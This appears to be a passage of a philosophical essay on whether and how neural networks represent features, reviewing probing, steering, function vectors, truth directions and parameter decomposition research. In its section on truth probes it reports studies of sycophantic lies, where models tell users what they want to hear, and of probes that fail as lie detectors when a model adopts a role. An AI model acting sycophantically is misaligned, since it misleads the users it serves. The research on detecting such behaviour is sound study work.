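On the weak view, a successful probe has found a representation, but on the strict view it has found only a candidate for one. If a probe does equally well on an untrained network, then that network also represents the feature on the weak view. Someone who holds the strict view would instead take the result as a warning that the candidate may be unused.

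One could separate the views by taking a state from which a probe reads the feature and changing the feature's value while keeping everything else as fixed as possible. For phrase boundaries in BERT, this would mean moving a word's activations from "starts a phrase" to "does not start a phrase", instead of deleting the distinction as Elazar and colleagues did. On the strict view, if BERT represents the boundary, its word predictions will shift towards words that fit in the middle of a phrase, and an equally large change in a random direction will not have this effect. The weak view implies neither result. If the predictions don't shift, its supporters can still say that BERT represents the boundary, and supporters of the strict view will deny it. In the Othello model the predictions did shift, so the board is represented on both views.

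A null result is harder to interpret. The probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one BERT uses, or BERT may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Before concluding that the network doesn't use the feature, a researcher would have to change every copy that a probe can find, at that layer and every later one.

A positive result from an intervention can also mislead. Suppose a classifier treats indoor scenes as evidence of cats, and a researcher trains a "cat" probe that actually reads unit B, which responds to indoor scenes. Switching B on will raise the score for "cat", just as it would if B represented cats. The intervention shows that the classifier uses B, but the researcher has to test the classifier on cats in gardens and on rooms without cats to find out whether it uses B as a sign of cats or of rooms.

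## Whether the relation holds when the context changes

Trying a cat probe on gardens and on rooms without cats tests whether its relation to cats is stable. A relation may hold when the wording changes, so that the network's state is much the same for "Paris is in France" and "France is where Paris is". It may also hold when the task changes, or on a dataset that someone else collected. It may reappear when researchers retrain the network from new random weights.

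The weak definition does not require the relation to reappear after retraining, because a retrained network performs a different computation. The claim determines which other changes in context matter. If a direction is supposed to represent whether a sentence about cities is true, the relation has to hold for sentences about cities, however they are worded. If it is supposed to represent truth in general, the relation also has to hold for arithmetic, for negations and for any statement in the middle of a long conversation. A frozen network's mapping is fixed, but that does not guarantee that the relation holds in any of these cases.

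### One direction for reading and another for changing

Most research on stability assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a stable state for a concept would be a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people meant three things by it. Some meant that the differences between pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way. Others meant that a linear probe can read the concept, and still others that adding a fixed vector to an activation pattern changes only that concept.

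To connect the three, Park and colleagues look at the last step of a language model. The model turns a text *x* into a final activation pattern λ(*x*), and its weights include a list of numbers γ(*y*) for each word *y*. The probability of the next word is

*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)).

It follows that

log [*P*(queen | *x*) / *P*(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference between the lists for "queen" and "king" works as a linear probe that measures, from the activation pattern, how much more likely the model is to produce "queen" than "king". If the differences for "woman" and "man" and all other such pairs are parallel to this one, the same direction distinguishes male from female in every pair.

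The direction that changes a concept can differ from the direction that reads it. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Sex and language are separable because English and French supply all four combinations: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Suppose their lists are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The reading direction is then (1, 0) for male to female and (1, 1) for English to French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation pattern raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount but doesn't change those of "roi" over "king". Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a direction that changes one concept without changing any concept separable from it must be at right angles to the reading directions of those other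 concepts.

They also show that the two directions coincide in suitable coordinates, where separable concepts lie at right angles. Training does not select these coordinates, because applying any reversible linear change to the words' lists and a compensating change to the activation patterns leaves the probabilities exactly the same. The angle between two directions therefore has no meaning until someone chooses the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

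Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between the vectors of paired words pointed in much more similar directions than the differences between those of random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction from French to Spanish calculated only from word pairs also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia. When they steered the model from male to female after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

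Directions built from word pairs are less likely than ordinary probes to pick up correlated features. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might also learn to detect "male", but the difference between "king" and "roi" would not include it. However, the method needs pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no such pairs exist for truthfulness. The results also cover only the model's last step, not its intermediate layers. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles Park and colleagues observed appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. If so, they are poor evidence that the coordinates reflect meaning, although the steering results don't depend on them.

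### States that drive a task but change with its format

A language model can work out a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will answer "dirty". Earlier research traced this ability to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Adding up the outputs of these heads gives a list of numbers called a function vector. Inserting the function vector for antonyms into another prompt can make the model produce antonyms, so researchers often took it to encode the concept "antonym".

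Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors stay the same when the format of the question changes. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The prompts illustrated seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French) and multiple choice. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

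The researchers chose attention heads in two ways. To find heads that cause the model to perform the task, they scrambled the examples ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →") and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer made up the function vector. To find heads that track the relation whatever the format, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scored well if its outputs were more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two with different relations. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

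Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). For concept vectors the average was 0.55, so format still affected them, but they grouped mainly by relation. The two methods also selected different heads, with no overlap in the top five in any model and at most four heads in common in the top 20.

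In the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of one relation with translations from English into French. Without steering, the model tended to translate. For "salty", the larger Llama model gave the beginning of the French word a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. Opiełka and colleagues then added an antonym vector. The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points, for each format the vector came from.

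| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou" (beginnings of French antonyms), +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start to output an answer option. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but concept vectors had a more consistent effect when the formats differed. In another test, a concept vector from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym when the prompt was in Spanish, which suggests that the vector represented "antonym" and the prompt determined the language.

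A state can therefore be used without being invariant. Function vectors satisfy Harding's use criterion, since the task depends on them, but they change with the format. Concept vectors are closer to invariant, but restoring their heads' outputs did not repair the model's performance on scrambled prompts, and adding the vectors to a prompt without examples had little effect. They seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task while the function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads may belong to a backup system.

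If the weak definition requires invariance to format, it selects the concept heads, and the strict definition selects the function heads. The two definitions conflict less if a representation only has to vary with the relation *within* each format. Function vectors do this, much as unit C had a different value for each combination of cat and setting. Under this looser requirement, they represent something like "antonym, in a multiple-choice question".

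Function vectors that are nearly at right angles can also still share an abstract concept along some direction. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity would reveal such a concept, but the lists (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine similarity of only 1/101, or about 0.01, even though both have a 1 in first place, where a later layer could read it. Something like this may happen in the larger Llama model. When the researchers inserted a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, so its output evidently contained something later layers could use. Moving outputs the other way had almost no effect, at 0.02 or less.

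### Reasons to expect stable states

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture of language models forces them to have stable directions. Attention heads pass on information by multiplying and adding, and so does the step that scores each word. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature a model communicates through such a step must lie in a subspace (a set of one or more directions) that is the same in every context.

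The proof assumes that some fixed weighted sum of the step's outputs recovers the feature in *all* contexts. That sum is also a weighted sum of the activations, with some list of weights *w*. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the activations must therefore have the same weighted sum, and can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. The proof is correct, but it assumes from the start that one direction works in every context. The theorem doesn't establish whether "antonym" or "true" is such a feature, so function vectors are not a counterexample to it.

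Their experiment provides some independent evidence. They trained a small model with a non-linear final step to divide numbers in arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as hours wrap round at 12. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent right. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. So a model with a non-linear final step can use a linear arrangement but doesn't have to, and whether it does can depend on the random starting weights.

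For paraphrases, the evidence comes from nine language models. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one original such as "What is the official language of France?" A group contained 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, some close ("What is the national currency of France?") and some remote. For each group, they looked for directions *v* with a high value of

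(variation along *v* when the meaning changes) / (variation along *v* when only the wording changes).

They then replaced the part of the original sentence's activations that lay along these directions with the same part from another sentence. In the Llama model, using a paraphrase changed the next-word probabilities by 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no change. Using a sentence with a different meaning from the same group changed them by 0.36, and using one from another group changed them by 0.99. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers chose directions that vary little between paraphrases, though they tested the swaps on sentences they had not used to find those directions.

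The method assumes that differences in meaning and in wording lie along roughly separate directions near each original sentence. The separation was incomplete, because swapping the rest of the activations between paraphrases also changed the output. Each group has its own directions, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not claim that one set works for all sentences. Their results support stability across wordings of one question, a much narrower claim than stability across topics or tasks.

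The directions also differed between models, enough to identify which of the nine models had produced a set of activations about 89 to 96 per cent of the time. The models could still agree in a more abstract way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, every model that gives the same output probabilities has it too. Two models could then both have a direction for "female", even if the direction is different in each.

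Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that some kinds of training produce invariance. Their example is a network that classifies handwritten digits both as odd or even and as large or small. They call its hidden layer abstract if the direction from even to odd is the same for small digits as for large ones. The parallelism score is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

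Suppose the activation patterns for small even, small odd, large even and large odd digits are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both steps from even to odd are (1, 0), so the score is 1. Suppose instead that each kind of digit activates its own unit, giving (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The steps are then (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. A probe that adds the second and fourth units still identifies every odd digit, but a probe trained only on small digits would learn nothing about the units for large ones. High accuracy on a mixed test set therefore does not show that a feature has one direction.

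Wang and colleagues prove that every best solution to such a task has a parallelism score of 1, under these conditions:

- The labels are exactly the features in question, and every combination of them is equally common.
- The inputs are either uncorrelated or organised mainly along the lines of the labels.
- Training includes a small penalty on large weights and reaches the best possible solution.
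- The hidden layer has at least two units per label.

The basic proof is for a network with one hidden layer, and it extends to deeper ones. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports similar results in networks that process sequences. In a typical network, a decoder explained 96 per cent of the variation when tested on combinations it had not been trained on, and 97 per cent when trained on all of them.

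A language model meets few of these conditions. Nobody trains it on the label "antonym", and the correct answer is a word in an open-ended question but a letter in a multiple-choice one. The proof is a reason to expect invariance where many tasks depend on the same feature in the same way, but it does not predict that a model will treat the two formats alike.

### Whether probes for truth transfer

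Truth is a harder test because true statements have little in common besides being true. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that separate true from false statements in language models and that transfer between datasets. The earlier truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann criticised failed particularly on negated sentences.

Later results suggest that transfer depends on the layer, the model and the pair of datasets. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements. On the negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they almost always ranked the false statement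 higher, while probes from the middle layers transferred well.

A score near 0 is more informative than a score at chance level. Perhaps the early layers record whether "Paris" and "France" go together, and adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing what those layers record. The probe would then be detecting a stable feature that was mislabeled as truth.

Garg found a similar reversal by comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier given only the wording. When trained on statements that one thing is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, this classifier got every answer wrong. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right 7 per cent of the time, so on this pair it did little more than follow the wording. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

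*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a dataset that reversed the expectation about lying also failed to transfer, scoring about 0.28. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Sycophancy was more separate from the other types in chat models than in base models, so post-training can make the relation less stable across contexts.

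A probe that works on every dataset it was trained on may have found a general direction, or it may have combined several specific ones, as the probe for odd digits did. Testing it on a dataset left out of training helps distinguish the two. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on three datasets and tested them on another. Compared with training on one dataset, this raised the score on two question sets by 31 and 28 points for Qwen2-7B, and by 42 and 33 for Mistral-7B. The paper describes the earlier failures as cases where a direction was present but "pointed elsewhere".

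Even a well-trained truth probe can reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained probes on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the probes began to score false answers as factual. The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking which answer the model ought to give, so they trained new ones on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new probes tracked factuality in both settings.

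They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to say that it is conscious, and another in which it describes the powers of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new probes kept working on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic they reversed and scored the false answers as factual. Other models had written the conversations, but this made little difference. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Steering along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

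These reversals show that the direction has no stable relation to truth, but not that its content changes. The direction might always stand for "true according to the character I am playing", and the state would then change because the character did. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit a model that adopts a role. Either way, using the probe as a lie detector is a problem, because it would detect no lie when the character is mistaken.

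### Circles, and networks without features

Some features do not fit on one line. If a model placed the days of the week along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days, and the months of the year, arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Day number *k* is then at roughly

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)),

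and adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions of this kind.

It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines activations from ordinary text that seem to lie between two weekdays. It replaces the last word of each passage with each of the seven days in turn and keeps the preceding text fixed. If that text shifts the activations for all seven days together, an activation between Monday and Tuesday reflects the passage and not a time between the two days.

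A circle lies in a plane, so a feature represented as a circle is an exception to "one feature, one direction" but still fits in a linear subspace. The recurrent networks that stored a symbol's position in a vector's order of magnitude are a more serious exception. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also separates two claims, that a layer stores features as a sum of directions and that a weighted sum can read them back. It proves that non-linear readers can do more than linear ones, but also that a layer could hold exponentially more features than it has neurons even if every feature must be linearly readable.

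A more radical objection is that much of a network may not consist of features. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argues this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The post distinguishes the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from the strong form, that directions with specific functions are enough to describe everything a network does. A lot of evidence supports the weak form, but finding many such directions gives little support to the strong form, because a network could have a clear direction for cats and still do most of its other computation through states that represent nothing in particular.

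*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers cite the hypothesis to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. A linear tool finds only linear structure, so we cannot tell from its successes how much of the network it has missed. In a later comment, the post's author says that a mechanism that is clearly useful but hard to describe in terms of directions would count against the strong form of the hypothesis, and cites the circular representation of days as evidence against the one-dimensional version. One could keep the hypothesis by counting circles as features too, but if the definition were widened often enough, the hypothesis would no longer rule anything out. The author also stresses in the discussion that a network might consist of directions that no human could interpret, or of interpretable features that are not directions.

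### What would show that a concept has no single representation

A probe may fail to transfer because it learned the wrong direction, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks a single representation of the concept. To show convincingly that a model represents antonyms separately in open-ended and multiple-choice questions, researchers would first have to find a state for each format that they can read and change with the expected effect on the answers. Removing either state would have to spoil the answers in its own format and leave those in the other intact. Researchers would also have to train a single direction on several formats together and find that it failed on a new format, both as a probe and in interventions.

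Opiełka and colleagues found that some of the same heads drive the task in different formats, and that outputs from multiple-choice prompts partly work in open-ended ones. The evidence fits a state with a shared part and a larger part that depends on the format.

Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of mapping the researchers had tried. The test could establish that the model has no single *linear* representation, but an unrestricted mapping, of the kind in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, could still group two separate states under the label "antonym in either format".

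For correctness, the closest existing result comes from the GPT-2 models in *The Confidence Manifold*. Training on three datasets improved their transfer by at most 5.2 points, far less than in the newer models. This could mean that GPT-2 has no general direction for correct answers, or that the direction exists but three datasets were too few to find it.

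## Whether weights represent, or only activations

The direction that a linear probe reads is a list of weights, which training adjusted until the probe picked out cats. A network's own weights are trained in much the same way, and people often say that they store the model's knowledge. But the weights stay the same whatever photograph the network is processing, so it is not obvious that they can represent cats in the way that an activation pattern might.

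### What training puts into a weight vector

The simplest case is logistic regression, which works like the linear probe and turns *w*·*h* + *b* into a probability *p*, here of a cat. Let *y* be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so that the error on an example is *y* − *p*. One step of training on the whole set changes *w* by

η Σ (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) *h*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training examples. If *w* starts at zero, it is therefore always a sum of training activations, each multiplied by the errors the model has made on it.

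Suppose the training set has two cats, at (1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0), and two dogs, at (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.8). With *w* and *b* at zero, every probability is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 for each cat and −0.5 for each dog. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives

*w* = 0.5 × (1, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1) − 0.5 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8).

The errors cancel out, so *b* stays at zero. The average activation pattern is (0.9, 0.1) for cats and (0.1, 0.9) for dogs, and *w* is the cat average minus the dog average. The dot product of *w* with a new pattern gives a score for "cat". A pattern of (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.48, and (0.1, 0.7) scores −0.48.

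In later steps, the examples that the model predicts worst count for more. After the first step, the error is −0.38 for the dog at (0.2, 0.8), which is nearer to the cats, and −0.31 for the other dog.

The weights leading into a hidden unit change by a similar rule, with an error signal passed back from later layers in place of *y* − *p*. But those weights usually start at random values, and the incoming activations change as earlier layers learn. The trained weights are therefore a sum of past activations added to their starting values.

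This makes a reasonable case that *w* represents a category. Training produced *w* from photographs of cats and dogs, and the classifier uses it to tell the two apart. *w* can also be wrong. If the labellers had mistaken foxes for cats, *w* would include foxes in the cat category, and the mistake would affect every photograph the classifier processed afterwards.

However, *w* represents at most a contrast, such as "cat rather than dog", and not simply "cat". If we keep the two cats but replace the dogs with birds at (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8), the first step gives (0, −0.8), so the first unit no longer affects the score. With the original *w*, a pattern of (1, 1), halfway between cat and dog, scores zero.

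### What fixed weights can carry information about

The main argument against weights as vehicles of representation is that they don't vary while the trained network runs. Unit A, the cat detector, carries 0.53 bits of information about whether a photograph contains a cat. The weights leading into A carry none, because they are the same for every photograph. On the weak view, then, the weights represent nothing about the current input.

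The weights might still carry information about the training data. If someone tossed a coin to decide whether to train the classifier on cats and dogs or on cats and birds, anyone who later found *w* = (0.8, −0.8) would learn which set was used, which is 1 bit. The amount depends on which other sets might have been used. If cats and dogs were the only possibility, *w* would carry no information about the training set. If the possibilities included a set with one cat at (1.8, 0.2) and one dog at (0.2, 1.8), no one could tell it from the original set by looking at *w*, because both give (0.8, −0.8).

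Activations have a similar limitation, since the information they carry also depends on a collection of inputs. But people run a classifier on many photographs, whereas they may train it only once, so the other training sets are imaginary and someone has to choose which ones to imagine. The same is true of a printed map, which does not change when the traveller moves and carries information about a coastline only because the coastline could have been different. Few people would conclude that the map represents nothing. The argument shows that weights do not represent the photograph the network is processing, but it leaves open whether they represent something about cats in general.

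A further objection is that different weights can compute the same function. If two hidden units swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network's outputs stay the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. With ReLU units, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. For any inputs,

3 × ReLU(0.8*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub>) = 1.5 × ReLU(1.6*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1.6*x*<sub>2</sub>).

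So neither a weight's size nor its place in the matrix can make it represent cats. Activations have the same problem, because those changes also reorder the activations and double one of them. These changes rule out claims about "weight number 12" but not claims that hold under every reordering and rescaling, such as the claim that some unit's incoming weights point in the direction (1, −1).

### Filters in the weights or regions of activation space

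The philosophers O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, argue that if neural networks compute, their weights must represent. They define a computation as a causal process shaped by the contents of representations. A hidden layer's activation pattern is the product of such a process, so it cannot have shaped that process. The weights turn inputs into hidden activations, so they must have content for that step to count as a computation.

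They were answering Ramsey, who objected in 1997 that nothing is gained by calling weights representations. In an ordinary program, one can point to the rule that governs a particular step, but Ramsey said that all of a trained network's know-how is spread over all its weights, and that no single weight stands for a command.

O'Brien and Opie replied by looking at all the weights leading into one hidden unit together. They trained small networks to name colours from the amount of light a surface reflects at 61 wavelengths. In one series, the networks had three hidden units and were trained on surfaces that people call red, green or blue, with about 25 of each. In a typical network, the 61 weights leading into one unit rose and fell across the wavelengths much as the average red surface's reflectance did. The weights into the other two units resembled the average green and the average blue.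 O'Brien and Opie describe each set of weights as a filter for inputs of a certain shape, with the dot product measuring how well an input fits.

Some resemblance between weights and inputs is expected because each training step adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. The dot product is also an imperfect measure of fit, because it grows with the size of the input. With *w* = (0.8, −0.8), the pattern (3, 2) scores 0.8 and (0.5, 0) scores only 0.4, although (0.5, 0) is much closer to *w* in direction. The premise that activations are only products is too strong, because the score *w*·*h* depends on the incoming activations as much as on the weights, and a hidden layer's activations affect the next layer.

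Nicholas Shea, whose later theory of content is discussed above, takes the vehicles of content to be regions of activation space. Training tends to gather the activation patterns for similar inputs into clusters, and on this account each cluster is a vehicle. In the example above, the two cats are 0.28 apart, while each cat is at least 1 away from every dog. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges anyone who attributes content to a network to be explicit about what bears it. His doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003), presents the proposal in detail.

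Shea accepts that a network's weights, together with its architecture and activation function, completely determine how it responds, but considers them too specific to explain why two networks trained on the same task both succeed. Such networks usually end up with quite different weights, but their activations can form the same clusters. Clusters also help to explain success on new inputs, because the next layer will process a new cat similarly if its activation pattern falls among those of earlier cats. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, cluster analysis showed that the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although the network was trained only to name individual sounds.

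O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks on a version of the task with five colours and compared the weights of every pair. The correlations were scattered around zero, but this is weaker support for Shea than it first seems, because two networks with the same three filters in a different order could also have a low correlation. If every network has a "red" filter somewhere, the filters are as general as Shea requires, even though the raw lists of weights are not.

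Weights and activations can both represent. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a language model has several kinds of representational vehicle, much as a natural language has both words and sentences, and distinguishes the content stored in weights from the content of activations. In a model's table of word embeddings, for example, the row of numbers for "cat" is a set of weights and is there whether or not a text mentions cats. When "cat" occurs in a text, the model copies that row into its first activation pattern. The numbers are the same, but only the activation indicates that the word has occurred at that point in the text.

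Mallory also thinks vehicles differ in format. Some are just labels, such as the arbitrary numbers that certain methods assign to pieces of text. Others represent through relations that the network exploits, like the structural representations discussed earlier. Attention heads exploit such relations by taking dot products between activations at different words. Simple recurrent networks have no such operation, because they compress everything they have read into one state. So the distances between the same word embeddings could represent something in one architecture and nothing in another.

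### Doubts about assigning meanings to parts

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, asks whether a network represents its subject as a scientific model does, and doubts that we are justified in matching parts of the network to parts of the world. In a simple linear regression, nearly every term stands for something measured. By contrast, physicists have modelled fluids with particles that hop around a grid in discrete steps. Such a model can represent large-scale patterns of flow, but the grid does not correspond to anything in the fluid. Duede thinks that deep networks are more like the grid model. Their inputs and outputs stand for real things, but the available evidence does not show that their hidden units and weights do.

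Duede criticizes a study of a network that predicts how much heat a material releases or absorbs when it forms. The researchers reported that early layers grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers captured interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assume what they need to prove, which is that the layers represent such things at all.

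Another argument concerns the claim that networks spread their representations over many units. If every weight helps to represent everything, then changing any weight changes every representation a little, and only the whole network can be said to represent anything. This argument is close to Ramsey's complaint, and it is partly empirical, because researchers can test whether a network needs all its weights for every input.

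### Splitting weights into parts

Since 2025, researchers have developed parameter decomposition as a way to run this test. Most earlier methods, such as sparse autoencoders, split up activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead treat all of a network's weights as one long list and split it into a sum of lists that are each shorter to describe. They aim for each input to need as few of these parts as possible. For example, if a language model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the model should need some part when that fact is relevant and work the same without it otherwise, even if the part is spread over several layers.

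Braun and colleagues tested the idea on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' superposition network, with five inputs and two hidden units. Each input has its own column of weights, and the method recovered all five columns. The recovered columns pointed in almost the right directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short. Another network used 50 hidden units to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input, and the method found a part for each function. Some parts also contributed slightly to another function. This happened more often when they divided the hidden units between two layers.

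Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ *u*<sub>*c*</sub>*v*<sub>*c*</sub><sup>⊤</sup>.

When such a matrix acts on an activation pattern *h*, it computes the dot product *v*·*h* and adds *u* times that number to the result. So *v* is a direction to read from, like the *w* that logistic regression learned, and *u* is a direction to write to.

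A second network estimates how much the model's output depends on each subcomponent at each word. Training pushes these estimates down, but the output must stay nearly the same when the subcomponents estimated to be unnecessary are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. An adversarial search finds the combinations that change the output most. Without the requirement that the output survive these removals, one could invent a separate set of weights for every training example and switch on the right one each time, which would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how it works.

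The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents across the whole model and needed only about 205 of them, or 2 per cent, at any one position in a text. This counts against the idea that every part of a network contributes to everything it does, although a single weight can still belong to many subcomponents. Duede's scepticism about single weights could therefore be right even if certain combinations of weights have a clear role.

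When Bushnaq and colleagues kept just the subcomponents with any estimated importance, the model predicted text only about as well as the original model had after 12 per cent of its training. The adversary could also still find damaging combinations if it searched long enough. The divergence from the original's predictions, where 0 would mean no difference, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320.

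The decomposition isn't unique either. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that when researchers decomposed the same model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their own method decomposes only the weights a model needs for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. On two short prompts, it gave much more consistent results.

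### Categories or operations

Many of the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found respond to recognisable categories. One is needed at words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another at words for times and places, such as "December" and "South". Others are easier to describe by what they do. Attention heads select earlier words by comparing a "query" computed at the current word with "keys" computed at earlier ones. Two subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, act together across several heads to make the model attend to the last few words. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduces this attention.

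The model needs the first of these two subcomponents at 97 per cent of positions and the second at nearly 100 per cent. Knowing that it needs the second one at a particular word therefore gives at most about 0.02 bits of information about anything. It would be strange to say that this subcomponent represents a category of words, but "attend to recent words" describes it well.

For subcomponents that respond to a category, both descriptions seem to fit, one for the reading direction and one for the writing direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that the model depends on at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all at colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this case because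 it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a neater version of this experiment on a larger, 12-layer model. The model had learned that programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. So what a subcomponent does can be changed without changing what it responds to.

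Vigouroux and Sharkey say that parameter decomposition aims to recover the algorithms a network implements, not to label its internal representations. On their view, the "numpy" subcomponent is an instruction to write "np" under certain conditions. Someone who thinks that only activations represent could add that *v*·*h* represents "numpy" when it is high, and that *v* is part of the mechanism that computes it. Someone who sides with O'Brien and Opie will say that *v* represents "numpy" whatever the value of *v*·*h*, because *v* is the filter the input has to match.

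The swap's result does not favor any of these descriptions, since they all predict it. A better test would be to continue training copies of the same model on text in which emoticons appear in the same places but end differently. If only the writing direction changed and the reading direction stayed the same, there would be some reason to treat *v* as a record of the category, separate from what the model does with it. One could then keep the endings the same and change which characters begin an emoticon, and *v* should change to match. If both directions changed every time, "an operation on emoticons" would be the better description, with no separate part for the category.

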